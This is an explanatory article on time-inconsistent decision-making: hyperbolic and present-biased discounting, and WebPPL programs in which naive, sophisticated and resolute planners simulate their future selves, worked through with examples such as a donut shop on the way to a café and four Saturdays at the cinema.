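# Time-inconsistent planners written as programs that simulate their future selves

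## What is time inconsistency, and why speak of future selves?

An agent is time-inconsistent if it ranks the same two future options one way now and the opposite way when the time comes, with no new information in between. For example, a person may plan in the evening to get up at seven, but at seven prefer to keep sleeping, even though the bed is as warm and the day's work as pressing as they expected.

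Economists and psychologists have used time inconsistency to explain procrastination, addiction, impulsive spending and people's willingness to pay for arrangements that restrict their own later choices. It also complicates models of planning. An agent that plans several steps ahead must assume something about its later choices, and a time-inconsistent agent could assume either the choices it would now like to make then or the ones it will actually make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote both assumptions as short programs in which the present agent simulates its later choices. They wanted to infer what people value from what they do, and that inference quickly goes wrong if every cigarette counts as evidence that the smoker wants to keep smoking.

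### Discounting, and a reversal in numbers

The conflict usually comes from how an agent weighs future rewards. A discount function D gives the factor D(d) by which the agent multiplies a reward that arrives d steps after the moment of evaluation, with D(0) = 1. Exponential discounting applies the same factor δ at every step, so D(d) = δ^d. Hyperbolic discounting uses D(d) = 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets the steepness. The hyperbolic function drops sharply at first and then becomes almost flat.

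Experimenters often ask people whether they would rather have 100 dollars after 30 days or 110 dollars after 31. According to the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, most people choose the 110, but many of them change their minds on day 30, when they could have the 100 immediately. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 reproduces this reversal. A month ahead, the 100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the 110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the 110. On day 30, the 100 is worth 100 and the 110, now a day away, is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the 100.

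A k of 1 per day implies extreme impatience about money, but any k above 0.1 produces a reversal for this pair of sums. Exponential discounting never does, because the ratio between the two values stays constant. With a factor of 0.95 a day, the sums are worth 21.46 and 22.43 a month ahead, and 100 and 104.50 on the day, a ratio of 1.045 both times.

### Strotz's theorem and what it assumes

Only exponential discounting has that constancy. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who must spread a fixed stock over a period of time. The consumer chooses the consumption path that looks best today but can reconsider at every later date. Strotz asked when the consumer will confirm the original path, if all expectations about future tastes and means come true. He found that this happens only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional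 rate, which he called the harmony case. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same seen from 1957 as from 1956.

Suppose an agent chooses, in discrete time, between a reward r at delay d and a larger reward R one step later. It prefers to wait if R/r is greater than D(d)/D(d+1). If D(d)/D(d+1) differs between two delays, we can choose r and R so that R/r lies between the two values. The agent will then wait at one delay and refuse to wait at the other, so its choice reverses as time passes. Only δ^d rules this out, because its ratio is the same at every delay. For the hyperbola with k = 1, the ratio is 2 at delay 0 and about 1.03 at delay 30, so an agent choosing between 100 and 110 one step later waits when the 100 is 30 steps away but takes it when it is available immediately.

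The theorem has conditions that people often omit when they quote it. Strotz assumed that the agent maximises a weighted sum of momentary utilities, and he left out risk. More importantly, he assumed that the weights depend only on the distance from now, which rules out a discount function that changes shape as the person ages. The calendar date can still affect how much a reward is worth in itself, as in his example of champagne on 26 September, his birthday.

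Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gave this last condition a name and showed what work it does. He separated three properties:

- *Stationarity* concerns rankings made at a single date. The ranking of two dated payments depends on the gap between them and stays the same if both move further off.
- *Time invariance* means that the agent judges a payment by its distance from today, in the same way whenever today happens to be.
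- *Time consistency* means that rankings of the same dated payments, made at different dates, agree.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. So Strotz's result applies only to time-invariant agents. Someone whose discounting changes with age could violate stationarity and still follow every plan they make.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out all such cases for an agent that acts in discrete steps and may use different weights at each step. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, at every step k, the weights it gives the remaining steps are a constant multiple of the weights it gave them at step 1. An agent that counts every reward up to a fixed date at full value and ignores later ones meets this condition, though its discounting isn't exponential. An agent that always looks two steps ahead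 does not meet it, and the paper puts this agent in a world where it can cash in at any step and the prize for doing so rises slightly each time (2/3, then 3/4, and so on). At every step the agent plans to wait once more and then cash in, so it never collects anything.

Halevy's distinction also affects how to read the many experiments that ask all their questions in one sitting. Crawford (2015), in *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, describes a study of very thirsty subjects in which 60 per cent chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30 per cent chose juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25. This is a failure of stationarity. It implies time inconsistency only if the same people, 20 minutes later, would choose between juice now and juice in five minutes as they did at the start. Halevy tested this kind of assumption by asking students at the University of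 British Columbia to choose between a sooner payment and one a week later, then offering them the choice again four or five weeks on. More than half were time-consistent, and a quarter of those had non-stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. So some people are time-inconsistent, but a reversal within one session is a fairly poor guide to who they are.

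### Present bias

Hyperbolic discounting is awkward to do mathematics with, and exponential discounting fits badly over short and long spans at once. Crawford points out that an exponential discounter who prefers today to tomorrow by one per cent would discount a reward a year away to 2.6 per cent of its value. Hardly anyone cares that little about next year, but plenty of people prefer today to tomorrow by at least one per cent.

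Beta-delta discounting handles this with one extra number, β. An immediate reward gets weight 1, and a reward delayed by d steps, where d is at least 1, gets weight βδ^d, with β below 1. Only the present is treated specially, which is why economists also call it present bias or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the form in 1968 to model generations that each weigh their own consumption against that of their descendants. David Laibson brought it into the study of individual consumers. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) considers a consumer who can put money into an asset that takes a period to sell, and shows that such discounting gives people a motive to restrict their own future choices.

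The extra parameter helps explain observed behaviour. Crawford cites a study of American food-stamp recipients, whose calorie intake fell by 10 to 15 per cent over the month between deliveries. An exponential model requires an annual discount factor of 0.23 to account for that decline, while a beta-delta model can account for it with β = 0.91 and a daily δ of 1.

The table compares the value of 100 dollars with that of 110 dollars a day later, as the date approaches. The beta-delta column uses β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

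| Days until the 100 | Exponential, 0.95 a day | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Beta-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.46 vs 22.43 | 3.23 vs 3.44 | 50 vs 55 |
| 9 | 63.02 vs 65.86 | 10 vs 10 | 50 vs 55 |
| 1 | 95 vs 99.28 | 50 vs 36.67 | 50 vs 55 |
| 0 | 100 vs 104.50 | 100 vs 55 | 100 vs 55 |

The hyperbolic agent starts to waver nine days ahead, while the beta-delta agent keeps its intention until the day itself and then drops it. A modeller who picks beta-delta therefore has to decide how long "now" lasts, because an agent whose "now" lasts an hour behaves quite differently from one whose "now" lasts a week.

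### States, acts, rewards and policies

The standard format for decision problems richer than a choice between two cheques is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for taking each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

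In the early riser example, the person chooses in the evening whether to leave the alarm clock within reach of the bed or carry it across the room, a small nuisance with a reward of −0.1. At seven the next morning, the person can get up or sleep on. Getting up has a reward of −6 and leads, one step later, to an hour of writing. The writing is equally likely to go well, for a reward of 20, or badly, for a reward of 0, so its expected reward is 10. Sleeping on has a reward of 0 if the clock is within reach and −3 if the person has to walk across the room to silence it.

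Suppose the discount factor is 1/(1 + d) instead. In the evening, seven o'clock is one step away and the desk is two, so getting up is worth −6/2 + 10/3 = 0.33, which is more than the 0 for sleeping on. At seven, getting up is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, which is less than sleeping on. This is the same preference reversal as before, now in a problem with states and chance.

A policy is a rule that specifies an act for every situation the agent might reach. Here it must specify an act for seven o'clock with the clock in reach and another for seven o'clock with the clock across the room, although only one of those mornings will happen. An everyday plan, by contrast, usually leaves out situations the planner doesn't expect. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy more broadly, as a choice of act for every possible history.

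People don't reliably take their best option, so modellers often use a softmax choice rule, under which the agent takes each act with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and almost always chooses the best act when α is very large. With α = 1, the person who at seven weighs −1 for getting up against 0 for staying in bed still gets up about 27% of the time.

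### A person as a series of selves

In the evening, the person has a clear view of what they should do at seven, but they will make the choice at seven, when they rank the options differently. Economists model this with a tool from game theory for situations in which several decision makers with different rankings each control one move. They treat the agent at each step t as a separate decision maker, the time-t self, which has its own ranking of outcomes and chooses only the act at that step.

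Strotz had already written that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls an estate's income, and everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next will take over. The brother in charge may try to bind his successors, or spend on his favourites while he can.

Speaking of future selves doesn't require a view about personal identity. A time-consistent agent has time-t selves too, but they agree about every plan, so one can ignore them. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, list reasons other than discounting for successive selves to disagree. An investor who weighs expected wealth against its variance will revise plans even with exponential discounting, and so will someone whose reference point moves with their circumstances. Speaking of separate selves does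 make it harder to say what is good for the person. Strotz concluded that the economist's usual deference to the consumer's own preferences loses its meaning here, since it's unclear which self to defer to.

When selves disagree, an earlier one can influence a later one through a commitment device, an act that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Strotz counted low-interest savings clubs among these devices, and admitted that he took his own academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. Putting the clock across the room is another. It changes the morning comparison to −1 for getting up against −3 for sleeping on, so the person gets up.

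Whether the evening self moves the clock across the room depends on what it assumes about the morning. A naive planner assumes that its later selves will rank options as it does now, so it expects to get up anyway, leaves the clock by the bed and sleeps in. A sophisticated planner predicts what its later selves will choose and picks its best act given those choices. It foresees that it would sleep in with the clock by the bed, so it moves the clock, for a total of 0.23 by the evening self's valuation. A resolute planner picks the best plan at the start and follows it even when a later self would prefer to deviate, so it leaves the clock by the bed, gets up anyway and receives the full 0.33.

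Strotz opened his paper with Ulysses, who asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Ulysses is therefore a sophisticated planner with a commitment device. A resolute Ulysses would have sailed past the Sirens untied. The term "pre-committed" can mislead, because control theorists such as Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo use it for a planner that keeps to its original plan, whether or not it has a commitment device. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it had once been the best one, though philosophers have since disputed this.

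## How is a time-inconsistent planner written as a program that calls itself?

The person with the alarm clock had to assume something about how they would act at seven o'clock before deciding where to put the clock. In Evans and colleagues' model, that assumption is one argument of a function call, and the number passed there determines whether the planner is naive or sophisticated. To see why, we can start with a planner that doesn't discount.

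### Two functions that call each other

In every state, a planner has to work out how good each act is and then choose one. The choice rule C is a softmax:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a))

Here s is the state, a is an act, and EU(s, a) is the expected utility of taking a in s. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are these exponentials, rescaled to add up to 1. Expected utility has its own rule:

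EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

U(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The second term covers everything that happens afterwards. The planner draws a next state s′ from the transition probabilities, draws an act a′ that it would take in s′, and evaluates how good a′ would be there. E averages over these draws.

The act a′ comes from C(s′), so C and EU are mutually recursive. C calls EU to choose an act, and EU calls C to get the next act. Each round of calls moves one step further into the future, so in a problem with finitely many steps the calls stop at the end and the values pass back to the present. (If two acts tie, the answer can depend on how the planner breaks the tie, but the noise-free problems below have no ties.) *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* compares this to game theory, where a decision maker has to coordinate with another rational agent, in this case the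 planner's own future self.

The rule for EU values a state by the act the planner is predicted to take there, even if that act is a bad one. It therefore contains no maximum, unlike the usual textbook rule, which values a state by the best act available. For a planner with no noise and no discounting, the two rules give the same value, because the predicted act is always the best one. The values can differ when the planner expects its later self to make mistakes or to rank the acts differently from how it ranks them now.

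### Adding the delay

To add hyperbolic discounting, Evans and colleagues give both functions one more argument, the delay d, which they explain in their talk slides as how far in the future the act would take place.

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

When the planner takes a real action, d is 0. When it simulates an action three steps ahead, d is 3 and the reward is multiplied by 1/(1 + 3k).

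C now takes a delay too, so we still need to specify which delay to use when drawing a′. The naive planner draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1), while the sophisticated planner draws it from C(s′, 0). Suppose it is evening and seven o'clock is one step away. The naive planner predicts its choice at seven by weighing the options as it does tonight, from one step away, while the sophisticated planner weighs them as it will at seven, when the delay is zero.

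The delay sets both how much a reward counts for the self who is planning and whose ranking decides the next choice. The naive planner uses the same delay for both. The choice at seven is one step away from the self who is planning, but the self who makes that choice will face it at delay 0. The sophisticated planner therefore predicts the choice at delay 0 and values the result at delay d + 1. It uses the morning self's priorities to forecast the choice without adopting them.

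A programmer could also reset the delay to 0 in both places. The delay would then never rise above 0, so the planner would never discount anything and would be time-consistent.

### The program

Evans and colleagues wrote their planners in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that looks like JavaScript. A probabilistic program makes random choices, and WebPPL can compute the probability of each result. The listing below follows their naive planner but renames the functions and adds a switch, `naive`.

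```
 1  var choose = dp.cache(function(state, delay) {
 2    return Infer({ model() {
 3      var act = uniformDraw(actsIn(state))
 4      factor(alpha * worth(state, act, delay))
 5      return act
 6    }})
 7  })
 8
 9  var worth = dp.cache(function(state, act, delay) {
10    if (state === 'done') {
11      return 0
12    } else {
13      var gain = rewardFor(state, act) / (1 + k * delay)
14      return gain + expectation(Infer({ model() {
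15        var next = transition(state, act)
16        var guess = sample(choose(next, naive ? delay + 1 : 0))
17        return worth(next, guess, delay + 1)
18      }}))
19    }
20  })
```

Lines 1 to 7 define `choose`, which is C in the equations. `Infer` on line 2 goes through every possible run of the block inside it and returns a probability for each result. Line 3 picks one of the available acts with equal probability. The `factor` statement on line 4 adds a number to the logarithm of a run's probability, so runs that picked a better act gain weight. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* illustrates `factor` with a program that draws n from 0, 1 and 2 and then calls `factor(n * n)`. The weights become e^0, e^1 and e^4, so n = 2 has a probability of about 94%. When the number added is α times expected utility, the result is the softmax rule. Line 5 returns the act, so `choose`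 gives a probability for every act.

The program chooses by drawing an act at random and then reweighting it. The book calls this planning as inference. The program treats its own act as an unknown and infers it, much as one would infer which of three coins landed heads after being told that two did.

Lines 9 to 20 define `worth`, which is EU. Lines 10 and 11 stop the recursion once the problem is over. The state `done` has one dummy act so that `choose` has something to return there. Line 13 discounts the reward for the act according to the current delay. Line 14 adds the average value of what follows. Line 15 draws the next state, line 16 predicts the act in that state, and line 17 values the predicted act with the delay one step longer.

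The program uses the delay for two purposes, on lines 16 and 17. Line 17 passes `delay + 1` for every planner, because the rewards are actually further away. Line 16 passes `delay + 1` for the naive planner and 0 for the sophisticated one, which is the only difference between their programs.

### Why the program stores its results

`dp.cache` stores the result of every call to a function, so that no result is computed twice. Without it the program is very slow. Each call of `worth` leads to two rounds of calls for the next state, one when line 16 compares the acts and another when line 17 values the one it sampled. With three acts in each state, each call leads to six more, so a plan ten steps deep needs about 60 million calls.

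Almost all of the uncached program's work is repetition. In the book's example, an agent on a number line can step left, step right or stay put. Three different two-step paths return it to its starting point, and the uncached program solves the same remaining problem separately for each. With the cache, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps.

Caching is safe here because `choose` returns a whole distribution, which is the same every time. A function that simulates one evening draws its acts at random, so a cached version would return the same evening on every call.

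The delay makes the store larger, since the program needs a separate entry for each state at each delay. The naive planner looks ahead from its current position and has to calculate again at each step, because every delay has changed. The sophisticated planner has to work out at the start what each later self will choose, with that self's delay starting at 0, so at later steps it can look up the answer in the store.

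### The dinner example

In the paper, the planners walk through a grid of streets with several restaurants. Alice, who is naive, heads for a vegetarian café and ends up in a donut shop she passes on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A smaller problem with the same structure is easier to calculate by hand:

| State | Act | Reward | Next state |
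|---|---|---|---|
| start | take the short route | 0 | shop door |
| start | take the long route | −0.25 | back street |
| shop door | buy a donut | 7 | done |
| shop door | walk on | 0 | café |
| back street | walk on | 0 | café |
| café | eat | 12 | done |

Either way, the person reaches the café at step 2. With k = 1, a reward counts in full at delay 0, for half at delay 1 and for a third at delay 2. Suppose for now that α is so large that the planner always takes the better act.

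The naive planner begins with `choose('start', 0)`. For the short route, line 16 calls `choose('shop door', 1)`, which compares a donut worth 7/2 = 3.5 with a café dinner worth 12/3 = 4. The planner predicts that it will walk on to the dinner, so it values the short route at 4. The long route leads to the same dinner but has an immediate penalty of 0.25, so it's worth 3.75, and the planner takes the short route. At the shop door it calls `choose('shop door', 0)`. The donut is now worth 7 and the dinner, one step away, is worth 12/2 = 6, so the planner buys the donut. It had expected the short route to be worth 4, but the donut is worth only 3.5 when valued from step 0.

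The sophisticated planner calls `choose('shop door', 0)` while it is still at the start. In that call, the donut's value of 7 beats 6, so the planner predicts that it will choose the donut. Line 17 then values the donut at delay 1, which gives 3.5. The 7 is used only for the prediction, not in the route's value. The planner takes the long route and eats at the café because that route is worth 3.75 and the short one 3.5.

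Suppose the reward for the café is c instead of 12. From the start, the planner prefers the dinner to the donut if c/3 is more than 3.5, which means c is above 10.5. At the shop door it prefers the dinner only if c/2 is more than 7, which means c is above 14. Its ranking therefore reverses only when c is between 10.5 and 14. Above 14, the sophisticated planner knows it will resist the donut and takes the short route. Between 10.5 and 11.25 the dinner isn't worth the detour, so it also takes the short route, knowing it will stop for the donut. A sophisticated planner can therefore do exactly what a naive one does, except that it foresees the result. The same happens if we remove the long route. Evans and colleagues note that their sophisticated agent avoids tempting states where it can, and still chooses inconsistently where it can't.

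### The same dinner with noise

At α = 1 the planners sometimes take the worse act, and the naive planner's mistake is now to predict the wrong probability. At the start, it compares 3.5 for stopping at the donut shop with 4 for not stopping, and predicts a 38% chance that it will stop. When it reaches the door, it compares 7 with 6, and the actual chance is 73%.

The naive planner values the short route at 0.38 × 3.5 + 0.62 × 4 = 3.81, slightly above the 3.75 for the long route, and takes it 52% of the time. The sophisticated planner uses the correct 73% instead of 38%, values the short route at 3.63, and takes it 47% of the time. The planners' predictions about the shop differ greatly, but they choose routes at similar rates because all the route values lie within 0.2 of each other, and a softmax with α = 1 gives nearly equal probabilities to options that close in value. At α = 10, the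 naive planner takes the short route 92% of the time and the sophisticated planner 8%.

Part of the 38% arises because discounting shrinks the gap between the values of the two options, which makes the softmax choice noisier. This would happen even without time inconsistency. The planner therefore expects a choice to be noisier the further away it is. If we divide the values at the shop door by the discount factor for one step, they become 7 and 8, and the predicted chance of stopping falls from 38% to 27%. With k = 1 and α = 1, the naive planner expects to choose almost at random between 7 and 12 if the choice is a hundred steps away. A modeller who fits this program to people is assuming that they expect their distant choices to be noisier, as well as assuming that they are naive.

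### When the planner is unsure of the state

So far the planner has known where it is and what is open. Evans and colleagues also wrote a version for a planner that doesn't. In place of the state s, this planner has a belief p(s), which gives a probability to each possible state, and an observation o. It first updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)

Then it averages over the states that it thinks possible:

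EU(p, o, a, d) = E[ U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(p(s | o), o′, a′, d + 1)] ]

The outer average is over states s drawn from the updated belief. The inner average is over the next state s′, the observation o′ the planner would make there, and the act a′ it would then take. The simulated later self therefore differs from the present one in what it knows as well as in what it wants. As before, the naive version takes a′ from delay d + 1, and the sophisticated version takes it from delay 0.

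The formula passes the belief p(s | o) to the next step unchanged. This works for facts that stay fixed during the walk, such as whether a restaurant is open today. If the hidden state can change between steps, the planner must also update its belief using the transition probabilities, as in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*.

Uncertainty about whether the café is open can change the sophisticated planner's choice. Suppose the café is open with probability 0.9 and the planner finds out only on arrival, so dinner there is worth 10.8 on average. The planner still predicts that it would buy the donut on the short route, which makes that route worth 3.5. The long route is now worth only 10.8/3 − 0.25 = 3.35, so the planner takes the short route and eats the donut. It takes the long route only if it is more than about 94% sure that the café is open.

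The same book uses the delay to model a different kind of error about oneself. Its "update-myopic" agent can learn from observations, but it assumes that it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. The program uses the delay only to predict what a later self will do, by checking whether that self still updates its belief, and not to discount rewards. The book compares this agent to the naive planner, since both simulate a later choice with the wrong delay. For an agent that merely ignores rewards beyond some horizon, the program uses the delay to value rewards, with a factor of 1 up to the horizon and 0 after it.

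### The resolute planner

All the delays above 0 exist only inside the planner's simulations. When the planner acts, the delay goes back to 0, and this reset is what makes the naive planner drop its plan. (It also means that an observer who wants to work back from acts to preferences needs only the choice probabilities at delay 0.) A short function that plays out the evening makes the reset visible:

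```
var live = function(state, step) {
  if (state === 'done') {
    return []
  } else {
    var act = sample(choose(state, resolute ? step : 0))
    return [act].concat(live(transition(state, act), step + 1))
  }
}
```

With `resolute` off, every real choice happens at delay 0. With it on, and with `naive` set to true in the first listing, the delay keeps counting from the moment the planner made its plan. At the shop door, the resolute planner calls `choose('shop door', 1)`. It compares 3.5 with 4, as the naive planner did in its forecast, and walks on to the café. The naive planner predicted that it would walk on too, but it doesn't.

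| Planner | Expects at the start | Route | Eats | Value from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4 | short | donut | 3.5 |
| Sophisticated | 3.75 | long | café dinner | 3.75 |
| Resolute | 4 | short | café dinner | 4 |

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, defined the three planners without a program, for any discount function. They write a policy's value with an extra index n, the delay, and start discounting as though n steps had already passed. A policy is resolute if, after any history, no other policy has a higher value with n equal to that history's length. It is naive if each act belongs to some policy that is best with n = 0, and sophisticated if each act is best with n = 0 given that the policy itself makes all later choices.

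One example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute planner buys and exercises, for a value of 1. The naive planner buys and goes home, for −1. The sophisticated planner has no route that avoids the temptation to go home, so the best it can do is not buy, for 0.

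The resolute planner never resets the delay, so it has to keep track of time. Skalse and Abate show this with a state that the agent can reach at step 0 or at step 2, where it chooses between 2 at once and 3 one step later. At step 0 the discounted values are 2 and 1.5, so the resolute planner takes the 2. At step 2 they are 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3. The state is the same both times, so no rule that depends only on the state can describe what this planner does. Such a rule is enough for the naive and sophisticated planners because they always act at delay 0.

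The resolute planner is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition, because at every step it gives the remaining steps the same weights it gave them at the start. Its discounting goes from steep to nearly flat as it ages, which keeps those weights the same. But the planner depends on its starting point, and restarting its clock at every step turns it back into the naive planner.

### Why the difference disappears under exponential discounting

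Skalse and Abate proved that with exponential discounting, a policy that is resolute, naive, sophisticated or optimal in the ordinary sense is also the other three. We can see most of the reason in the listing if we replace the discount on line 13 with γ^delay, where γ is a constant below 1, and again suppose that the planner makes no errors.

Now every extra step of delay multiplies every reward by γ, so `worth` at delay d returns γ^d times what it returns at delay 0. This holds for the last act before the end because only one reward is left. One step earlier, line 16 predicts a choice. The naive planner compares the acts at delay d + 1 and the sophisticated planner compares them at delay 0, but the two sets of values differ only by the factor γ^(d+1). That factor is the same for every act, so both planners predict the same act, and its value also scales by γ with each step of delay. The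 same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. So the switch on line 16 makes no difference, and neither does the choice between `step` and 0 in `live`.

The argument fails under hyperbolic discounting. Going from delay 0 to delay 1 halves the donut's value, from 7 to 3.5, but reduces the dinner's value by only a third, from 6 to 4.

The three planners therefore agree. Skalse and Abate use policy iteration to show that the sophisticated planner is also optimal. This standard method switches a policy to a better act in any state where one exists, and stops when no switch helps. A sophisticated policy is one that policy iteration would leave unchanged. Under exponential discounting, a policy that no single switch can improve is the best of all policies. Under hyperbolic discounting, it may not be. In the dinner example, neither the self at the start nor the self at the shop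 door can do better by changing only its own act, yet the self at the start would prefer the short route followed by walking on.

An exponential discounter decides between the donut and dinner by comparing 7 with 12γ, and the result is the same at the start as at the shop door. All three planners take the short route whatever γ is, walking past the shop if γ is above 7/12 and buying the donut if it is below. Taking the long route would mean losing 0.25 to prevent a choice that the planner at the start already agrees with.

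The theorem applies to planners without noise, and it fails in the listing once α is finite. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the naive planner predicts a 3.2% chance of stopping for the donut, but the real chance is 2.2%. This happens because the gap between the values passed to the softmax is smaller at delay 1 than at delay 0, which also inflated the 38% earlier. Dividing the values on line 4 by γ^delay before the softmax makes the prediction match the real chance again.

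Skalse and Abate avoid the problem by defining planners that choose with softmax noise now but assume their later selves will choose without noise. Their naive and sophisticated planners therefore both reduce to the ordinary softmax planner when discounting is exponential. The assumption also changes the results in the hyperbolic dinner. At α = 1, their naive planner is certain it will walk past the shop and takes the short route 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the planner of Evans and colleagues, which expects to make mistakes later.

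## Does it pay to foresee one's own change of mind?

The sophisticated planner did better in the dinner example, but only because there was a second route to the café that was not much worse. In other problems, a planner that foresees its own weakness ends up worse off than one that doesn't.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* has a larger version of the dinner problem, in which foresight does help. Bob leaves work and can eat at either of two identical donut shops or at a vegetarian salad bar. The nearer donut shop is four steps away. In a different direction, the main street passes the other donut shop after five steps and reaches the salad bar after seven. A side street leaves the main street before that shop and rejoins it just before the salad bar, which is nine steps away by this route.

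Every restaurant has two rewards, one on eating and one a step later, for how Bob feels afterwards. Suppose a donut gives 10 and then −10, the salad gives −10 and then 20, and walking costs nothing. With k = 1, a meal n steps away is worth its first reward divided by n + 1 plus its second divided by n + 2. At the start, Bob's options compare like this:

| Option | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
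| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 0.33 |
| Farther donut shop | 5 | 0.24 |
| Salad bar by the main street | 7 | 0.97 |
| Salad bar by the side street | 9 | 0.82 |

If Bob is naive, he sets off up the main street for the salad. One step before he is beside the donut shop, he still prefers the salad, by 1.33 to 0.83. Beside the shop, the donut is worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 and the salad −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.50, so he goes in. He has walked five steps for a donut he could have had in four, which an exponential discounter without noise would never do.

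If Bob is sophisticated, he knows he would end up with a donut on the main street, so he values that route at 0.24 and takes the side street. He loses the 0.15 between 0.82 and 0.97 because he can't trust himself to resist the donut.

Now suppose the side street is closed. Evans and colleagues point out that the sophisticated planner would then go straight to the nearer donut shop, unless it liked the salad enough to resist. Foresight would save Bob one step. He would give up on the salad before setting out, but he would lose nothing by this, since he was never going to get it. Sometimes, though, a planner gives up early on something it would otherwise have got, at least in part.

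### Four Saturdays

The standard examples come from economics. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies a person who must do something exactly once and can choose only whether to do it now or wait. The person has beta-delta preferences with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so anything in the future counts for half as much as it would now. On four consecutive Saturdays, the local cinema shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp film, which the person values at 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively.

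Suppose the person must write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward comes later and is the same whenever they write it. Someone with no present bias (β = 1) writes it on the first Saturday and loses only 3.

The naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. A week later, they compare 5 with half of 8 and go again. On the third Saturday, they compare 8 with half of 13, go a third time, and have to miss the Depp film. Each time, they expected to write the report the following Saturday.

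The sophisticated person reasons backwards, as the program does when it calls `choose` with a delay of 0. On the third Saturday they would go to the cinema, since 8 is more than 6.5. On the second Saturday they would therefore have to miss either the good film, at a felt cost of 5, or the Depp film, at a felt cost of 6.5, so they would write the report. Knowing this, on the first Saturday they still procrastinate, but only by a week, because writing the report on the second Saturday has a felt cost of 2.5 instead of 3.

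Now suppose there's no report, and the person has one free ticket to use on any of the four Saturdays. A person with no present bias waits for the Depp film. A naive person plans to do the same and skips the first two films, but on the third Saturday prefers 8 now to half of 13 and uses the ticket. A sophisticated person foresees this, so on the second Saturday they would prefer 5 now to half of 8 and use the ticket then. They foresee that too, so on the first Saturday they prefer 3 now to half of 5 and watch the mediocre film.

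| Person | Writes the report on | Uses the ticket on |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1st Saturday, missing 3 | 4th Saturday, seeing 13 |
| Sophisticated | 2nd Saturday, missing 5 | 1st Saturday, seeing 3 |
| Naive | 4th Saturday, missing 13 | 3rd Saturday, seeing 8 |

The two problems differ only in whether the unpleasant part or the pleasant part comes first. When the unpleasant part comes first, the planner is tempted to wait, but foreseeing that it will keep waiting makes waiting look worse. When the pleasant part comes first, the planner is tempted to act, and foreseeing that it will give in later makes holding out look pointless.

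In both problems the sophisticated person acts before the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks like these the sophisticated person never acts later. Both people have the same preferences. The naive person thinks they can choose any later date, so they act today only if today is better than all of them. The sophisticated person acts today if it is better than the one date on which they expect to act if they wait. So whenever the naive person would act, the sophisticated one would too.

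This means that sophisticated people can act too early. In another of the paper's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The finished paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sport they would miss on television is worth 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best, with a surplus of 10 against 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But with β = 1/2, the person would put it off on Saturday, because writing then is worth 18/2 − 8 = 1, which is less than half of Sunday's surplus, 2.5. The sophisticated person foresees this on Friday, so they compare writing now, worth 12/2 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, worth 2.5. They write on Friday, a day earlier than somebody with no bias towards the present.

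### Why the ticket unravels

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the ticket problem to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before brings no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The sophisticated person's patience fails in the same way, working back from the one Saturday when they can't resist.

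In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a little uncertainty about the other player can restore cooperation for most of the game. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that something similar might help here but see two problems. Cooperation in the game still breaks down near the end, and the loss from that could be large. Also, each Saturday's self acts only once, so patience could spread only if a person were unsure of their own β and took last week's waiting as evidence that they would wait next week.

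The collapse depends on the cinema being open on the third Saturday. If it were closed that day, the sophisticated person would compare 5 with half of 13 on the second Saturday and wait, so they would also wait on the first and see the Depp film. Opening the cinema on the third Saturday moves them from the best film to the worst, even though they never go that day.

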